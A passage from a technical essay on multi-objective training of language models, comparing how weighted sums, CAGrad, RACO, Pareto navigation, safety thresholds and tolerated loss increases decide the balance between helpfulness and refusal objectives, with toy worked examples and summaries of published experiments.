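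The theorem describes training that trades objectives against each other, not training under the no-harm rule. λ sets how much of one objective is given up for another, and the result is the same as training once on a weighted sum. In the example, helpfulness training alone would raise the probability of a full answer to 71%, and safety training would then lower it to 33%. The safety training lowers the average helpfulness of the model's answers, so a rule that protected helpfulness would forbid it.

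The theorem also assumes that each stage reaches its exact optimum, which real training doesn't do. Wachi and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, for helpfulness and safety in both orders, using DPO for each stage and GPT-4 as the judge. The results were mostly comparable, but one of the safety-first settings showed a noticeable gap. They suspect the gap came from the model's limited capacity or imperfect optimization. They also used a penalty strength of 0.1 when helpfulness came first and 0.01 when safety came first, so the two orders could have given different results even with perfect optimization.

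### Telling ordinary persistence from entrenchment

Even in ordinary training, where no rule protects what was learned earlier, early training can leave a trace simply because later training doesn't reward removing it. In *Fresh in Memory* (2025), Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger taught Llama-3.2-1B facts about people with made-up names, in six batches one after another. A simple classifier could then tell from the model's internal activations for a name whether it came from the first batch or the last, with more than 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all six batches mixed together, which didn't reward keeping them apart, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Such a trace need not affect what a model does.

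Early behaviour can also survive where later training provides little gradient. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) analyses how supervised fine-tuning and DPO teach a model to refuse. Under its assumptions, nearly all of the gradient comes from the first few tokens of an answer, and the trained model stays close to the original at later positions. A developer who saw harmful behaviour return partway through an answer might mistake this for entrenchment, when the training signal there was too weak to change the behaviour.

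Later training clearly outweighed early training in three of the experiments. Web text cancelled the benefit of earlier safety text, distillation cancelled the gains from reinforcement learning, and a second round of supervised fine-tuning could always balance a political preference. In each case, the later stage gave the model a target or feedback for every token. Early preferences were harder to remove with DPO and GRPO, which give feedback mostly on whole answers. This suggests that persistence depends partly on the kind of later training, but the experiments differ in too many ways to establish that token-level feedback is the reason.

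None of these experiments protected an objective, so they can't measure what the no-harm rule adds. The KL penalties in DPO and SACPO don't count as protection, because enough reward can outweigh them.

Whether the order of training favours the first or the last objective may be much stronger evidence of entrenchment than the survival of some early behaviour. In the toy model of helpfulness and refusal, ordinary training on one objective after the other ends at the best point for the last objective, while the no-harm rule can hold the model at the best point for the first. If language models behaved the same way, moving an objective from first to last would help it under ordinary training and hurt it under the rule.

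The web and safety copies of OLMo would be good models for testing how one-sided projection changes the influence of early training, since their histories differ in one known respect. A researcher could repeat the DPO stage on both copies, using projection to protect refusals. Without that protection, the safety copy lost 8.2 fewer points of refusal than the web copy. If projection narrowed that gap, it would be reducing the influence of early training on refusals, though the copies might then differ more in how helpful they became.

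## Choosing the end point: weights, thresholds and tolerated losses

Under the no-harm rule, the balance between helpfulness and refusals depends partly on where training began and which updates came first. A developer who wants to choose that balance usually has to let some losses rise. The main options are to fix the weight of each loss, steer training towards a target, set a limit for each protected loss, or let each protected loss rise slightly above its current level.

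### Fixed weights

Weights determine the end point before training starts. Take the two conflicting bowls again, with an old loss of (x − 1)² + y² and a new loss of (x + 1)² + y². If the new loss has weight w and the old loss has weight 1 − w, training ends at (1 − 2w, 0) from every starting point. The old loss is then 4w² and the new loss is 4(1 − w)².

Weights have this effect only if training minimizes the weighted sum. *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026) describes a set-up that multiplies each gradient by a preference weight and then passes the results to a method such as MGDA, which computes its own weights. The preference weights change MGDA's path, but it can still stop at any Pareto stationary point, because multiplying gradients by positive numbers doesn't change which points are Pareto stationary.

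#### Do weighted sums perform worse?

Research since 2022 gives little reason to think that methods like PCGrad produce much better models than a weighted sum, which might have made an arbitrary end point worth accepting. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) ran large experiments on language and vision tasks and found that these methods achieved nothing beyond what ordinary training on a weighted average could. Their argument depends on tuning the weights.

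Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, reached a similar conclusion without tuning any weights. They added the losses and used standard regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. No special method, including MGDA and PCGrad, consistently beat this. On images containing two digits, for example, the confidence intervals over ten runs overlapped for all the methods. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods work partly by acting as regularizers. The plain sum also needs only one gradient computation per step, while most of the special methods need one for each objective.

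Later work has mostly turned to finding good weights with less computation. *AutoScale* (2025) accepts that weighted sums often match or beat the alternatives in practice, but describes finding the weights efficiently as an open problem. Trying ten values for each weight takes ten training runs with two objectives and 10,000 with five. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) avoided such a search by fixing the weights at values that CAGrad and two similar methods had produced, but those values reflect how the methods responded to the gradients rather than how much anyone values each objective. Equal weights need no search, but *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that they can lead to unsatisfactory performance on some tasks.

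These comparisons mainly measure how well the models perform. They don't test whether a developer who assigns a weight to refusals gets the intended amount of refusal.

#### When a weighted objective gets worse

An objective can get worse even when it has a substantial weight. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained small Qwen language models on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. In some runs, accuracy quickly fell as the answers became short and tidy. On certain models, every existing method they tested, including MGDA and methods that adjust the weights during training, improved some objectives at the expense of others. Batch noise and finite steps could explain why MGDA failed.

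They explain the problem with a formula. If s is the weighted total score of an answer and r_m its reward on objective m, a small training step of size η changes the average reward by about

η × Cov(r_m, s)

The covariance is taken over answers the model currently produces. It is positive if answers with a high total also tend to do well on objective m.

Suppose half of a model's answers are long and correct, scoring 1 for accuracy and 0 for conciseness and clarity. The other half are short and wrong, scoring 0 for accuracy and 1 for the other two. With equal weights, the long answers total ⅓ and the short ones ⅔, so the covariance between accuracy and the weighted total is about −0.08 and training makes the model less accurate. Raising the weight on accuracy to 0.6 and lowering the others to 0.2 changes the covariance to +0.05, so training makes the model more accurate. A short, correct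 answer would satisfy all three objectives, but this kind of training can't reinforce answers the model never gives.

The effect of a given set of weights depends on the model's current behaviour. Qwen3-1.7B-Base could improve on all three objectives under the same procedures that caused trouble for two Qwen2.5 models. Fixed weights don't remove this kind of dependence on the starting point, although the models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the difference.

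Lu and Jiang's remedy raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance stays below a target. It balanced the three objectives better than the alternatives did. However, the weights can only rise, and how far each one rises depends on what happens during the run, so the developer again discovers the final trade-off only after training.

### Steering towards a target

#### CAGrad

CAGrad, the method that Liu and colleagues designed to stay close to the average gradient g_0, chooses d at each step to maximize

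min_i ⟨g_i, d⟩ subject to ‖d − g_0‖ ≤ c‖g_0‖

The condition keeps d inside a ball around the average gradient, with a radius of c times that gradient's length. Within the ball, CAGrad picks the direction that maximizes the smallest improvement across the objectives. With c = 0, CAGrad is ordinary training on the average loss, and as c grows, its direction approaches MGDA's.

The value of c also determines whether CAGrad has a definite target. Suppose the average loss is smooth enough that its gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved, and the step size η is at most 1/M. One step then changes the average loss by at most

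−η⟨g_0, d⟩ + ½η‖d‖² = ½η(‖d − g_0‖² − ‖g_0‖²) ≤ −½η(1 − c²)‖g_0‖²

If c is below 1, the average loss keeps falling as long as g_0 isn't zero, so training approaches a stationary point of the average loss. If c is 1 or more, the ball contains d = 0. At a Pareto stationary point, no direction lowers every loss, so d = 0 is optimal and CAGrad can stop there.

In the two-bowl example at (0.8, 0), the old gradient is (−0.4, 0), the new one is (3.6, 0), and their average is (1.6, 0). With c = 0.5, CAGrad chooses d = (0.8, 0), the direction in the ball that harms the old objective least. It moves towards (0, 0) at half the speed of ordinary training, raising the old loss from 0.04 to 1. With c = 1, it chooses d = 0 and stays at (0.8, 0). CAGrad can aim for a particular trade-off only because it allows updates that hurt an objective when c is below 1.

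A neural network's average loss may have many stationary points, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the same end point from every start. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that runs with different values of c below 1 may also end at different points. CAGrad needs a gradient for each objective, but sampling only some objectives at each step reduces the computation. On 50 robot tasks, the sampled version ran five times as fast as PCGrad and succeeded about as often.

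#### Choosing the weights in CAGrad

A developer who doesn't want to weight the objectives equally can centre the ball on a weighted gradient instead of the average. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* does this for language models with RACO, a method that trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. If c is below 1 and the losses are smooth, any point that training converges to is a stationary point of the developer's chosen weighted loss.

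RACO also limits how far CAGrad can shift the update towards an objective with a low weight. Suppose the user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and refusals 0.2, and CAGrad's correction would use 0.3 and 0.7. RACO lowers any weight in the correction that exceeds the user's, leaving 0.3 and 0.2. The share of the correction that goes to refusals falls from 70% to 40%. In a text summarization experiment, this clipping improved results on both objectives when the user's weights were very unequal.

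The safety experiments used four Qwen and Gemma models, each with about four billion parameters, trained on separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 then judged their answers against those from two rival methods, including DPO on a plain weighted sum. The judge's instructions gave priority to harmlessness.

With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won all eight comparisons, with win rates from 53% to 77%. With the same weight on harmlessness, it lost at least three, and its lowest win rate was 43%. According to the paper, RACO's models were then slightly less harmless than rival models but much more helpful. That may be a better compromise overall, but a developer who put most of the weight on safety might reasonably have wanted the safer model.

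In the two-bowl example, RACO and a plain weighted sum would end at the same point. They can produce different language models because a network has many stationary points, and because training usually stops before reaching one. The weights therefore determine less about the finished model than a reader might expect from the theorem.

#### Pareto navigation

Pareto navigation, introduced by Ye and Liu, looks for the Pareto optimal model that minimizes an extra criterion F. For example, F could measure how far the model's losses are from a set of target values. Let G be the squared length of MGDA's update, which is zero at a Pareto stationary point. While G is above a small tolerance, the method chooses the d closest to the gradient of F that satisfies

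⟨g_i, d⟩ ≥ αG for every objective i

The positive number α sets how quickly every loss must fall. When G drops below the tolerance, the method removes this condition and follows F alone.

Suppose a developer wants the losses of the two bowls to be equal and sets F to their squared difference, 16x². Training starts at (0.8, 1), where the old loss is 1.04 and the new loss is 4.24. With a small enough α, the model curves around (1, 0) and ends next to (0, 0), without raising either loss on the way. This is close to the harmless path that MGDA and PCGrad miss. With a large α, the model first drops almost straight down to the line between the two best points, then slides along it to the same end point, which raises the old loss from about 0.04 to 1.

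Pareto navigation thus suspends the no-harm rule near the Pareto set and leaves a weaker guarantee. Once the model has come close to the set, its losses are always at least as good as those of some nearly stationary point, but that point can change during training. Ye and Liu prove only local results about F, so a network could still settle at a poor value of F. On a test problem with ten parameters, the method reached the targets Ye and Liu had chosen, while weighted sums found only the two extreme trade-offs.

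A target can also be a ratio between the losses or a range for each one. When the model meets the target, *PMGDA* (Zhang, Lin and Zhang, 2024) lowers all the losses while keeping the target met. Otherwise, it moves the model towards the target and accepts some increase in the losses. An exact ratio picks out one point in the two-bowl example, but a range may contain many Pareto optimal points. Since the method behaves like MGDA inside the range, the starting point can still affect which one it reaches.

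### Thresholds

A threshold protects a minimum standard instead of the current level. With two objectives, training minimizes one loss while keeping the other at or below a limit b. Unlike the limits under the no-harm rule, b doesn't tighten when the protected loss falls, so later training can give up earlier gains that the developer never asked to keep.

A threshold can also give a safety objective added late priority over earlier ones. In the two-bowl example, suppose the developer requires a new loss of at most 1 and otherwise wants the lowest possible old loss. A model that has finished training on the old objective, at (1, 0), has a new loss of 4. Training must first lower that loss, even if the old loss rises, and it ends at (0, 0). A model that starts at the new objective's best point, (−1, 0), already meets the requirement, so training can lower its old loss until it also reaches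 (0, 0).

But the developer needs to know which thresholds are achievable. In this example, a model can meet both thresholds only if √b_old + √b_new is at least 2. No model can meet thresholds of 0.25 for the old loss and 1 for the new loss, though each might look reasonable by itself.

#### CoMOGA

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025) combines fixed safety thresholds with a no-harm rule for the other objectives, which are rewards to be raised. If the current system meets every safety threshold, the paper's method, CoMOGA, looks for the smallest update that improves each reward in proportion to the user's preference for it without crossing a threshold. If the system violates a threshold, CoMOGA uses only the safety objectives to compute updates until the violation ends.

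The CoMOGA paper reports that the method reaches its optimal set "from any starting position". The evidence for this is a toy problem with two parameters and four starting points. Runs that reach the set may also end at different points on it. The convergence proof covers a modified version with finitely many states and actions, and it guarantees only that the method converges to some optimal policy. The starting point can therefore still affect how CoMOGA balances the rewards, even though the safety limits stay fixed.

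CoMOGA met all the safety thresholds in simulations of walking robots and of vehicles avoiding obstacles. When a weighted sum replaced its rule against lowering any reward, it still met the thresholds on the walking tasks but gave a worse set of trade-offs. However, Kim and colleagues warn that the rule may restrict CoMOGA to a narrow part of the Pareto front, and they suggest relaxing it in future work.

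#### MOPO

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) introduces MOPO, a method for language models that maximizes one primary objective while keeping the others above minimum thresholds. The weight on each secondary objective rises when that objective is below its threshold and falls when it is above. To allow for errors in limited data, MOPO compares a deliberately pessimistic estimate of each secondary objective with its threshold.

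The right thresholds are unknown in advance, so the practical version resets each one at regular intervals to a fraction of the level that a recent version of the model reached. If people prefer the model's answers on safety 60% of the time and the fraction is 0.9, the threshold is 54%. If safety falls to that level before the next reset, the new threshold is 48.6%. After ten such declines, safety could be about 21% without ever having fallen below the threshold that applied at the time. This is a worst case, and Agnihotri and colleagues report that their results were stable across different fractions and reset intervals. But a developer who needs a guaranteed minimum should set it separately and never lower it.

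MOPO was used to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters for helpfulness, humour and harmlessness together. The model scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness (higher is better). The strongest rival scored 0.18, 0.07 and 0.20, so MOPO was much better on the first two objectives and slightly worse on harmlessness. As with RACO, the method with the better overall balance did not produce the safest model.

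### Tolerated losses

The smallest departure from the no-harm rule is to let a protected loss rise by up to a fixed amount ε above its starting level. This sets a threshold just above the starting loss, so the developer doesn't need to know the best achievable level in advance.

In the two-bowl example, let training start at the old objective's minimum, (1, 0), where the strict rule blocks all progress on the new objective. If the old loss may rise to ε, the model can move a distance of √ε towards the new objective's best point. The new loss then falls from 4 to

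(2 − √ε)²

The table shows how much the new objective improves with each increase in the tolerated loss, ε. The last column gives the weight on the new objective, √ε/2, at which optimizing a weighted sum would lead to the same point.

| Allowed rise in the old loss | Lowest new loss | Fall in the new loss per unit of extra allowance | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | – | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 39 | 0.05 |
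| 0.25 | 2.25 | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The first small rise allowed in the old loss gives by far the largest reduction in the new loss per unit of rise. At any smooth minimum of the old loss with curvature c, a rise of ε permits a move of √(2ε/c). If the model can move directly against the new loss's gradient g_new, this lowers the new loss by roughly ‖g_new‖√(2ε/c). For a tiny ε, the square root is much larger than ε.

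Allowing a small increase in the old loss lowers the new loss by less when the old loss is still above its minimum and the two gradients oppose each other. Starting from (0.5, 0), where the old loss is already 0.25, letting it rise by another 0.01 lowers the new loss from 2.25 to only about 2.22. The new loss falls by about 3 times the increase in the old loss, compared with 39 times when starting at the old loss's minimum. Since large language models rarely reach an exact minimum, a developer should measure this ratio for a small allowance before relying on it.

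An allowance also has no effect unless the training method can use it. MGDA, for example, stays at (1, 0) however large ε is. A simple alternative is to follow the new gradient until the old loss reaches its limit, then accept only steps that keep the old loss within that limit.

#### What to measure the rise against

Measuring each rise in loss from the last accepted model allows the same drift that Hamm and Zhang found with repeated version gates. The table shows how far the drift can go in the two-bowl example if each update may raise the old loss by up to 0.01.

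| Accepted updates | Highest old loss, compared with the last model | New loss at that point | Highest old loss, compared with the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 4 | 0 | 0.01 |

After 100 updates, the model can be where training on an equally weighted sum of the objectives would have put it, although nobody chose equal weights. After 400, it can be at the new objective's best point, where ordinary training on that objective alone would end, so the tolerance has given the old objective no lasting protection.

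Comparing every update with the first model prevents this, but this fixed baseline doesn't protect later improvements. If the old loss starts at 0.5 and training lowers it to 0.1, a limit of 0.51 would still let it rise back to 0.5. Comparing with the best level so far would protect those improvements, but the end point would again depend on which objective improved first. A developer can instead start with the first model's loss as the baseline and lower it only when they decide a gain is worth preserving.

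Order can also matter when several late objectives share one allowance. If refusal training uses up the full 0.01, an honesty objective added afterwards may have no room to improve, just as refusals had none under the strict rule. Training the late objectives together, or reserving part of the allowance for each, would avoid giving most of it to whichever comes first.
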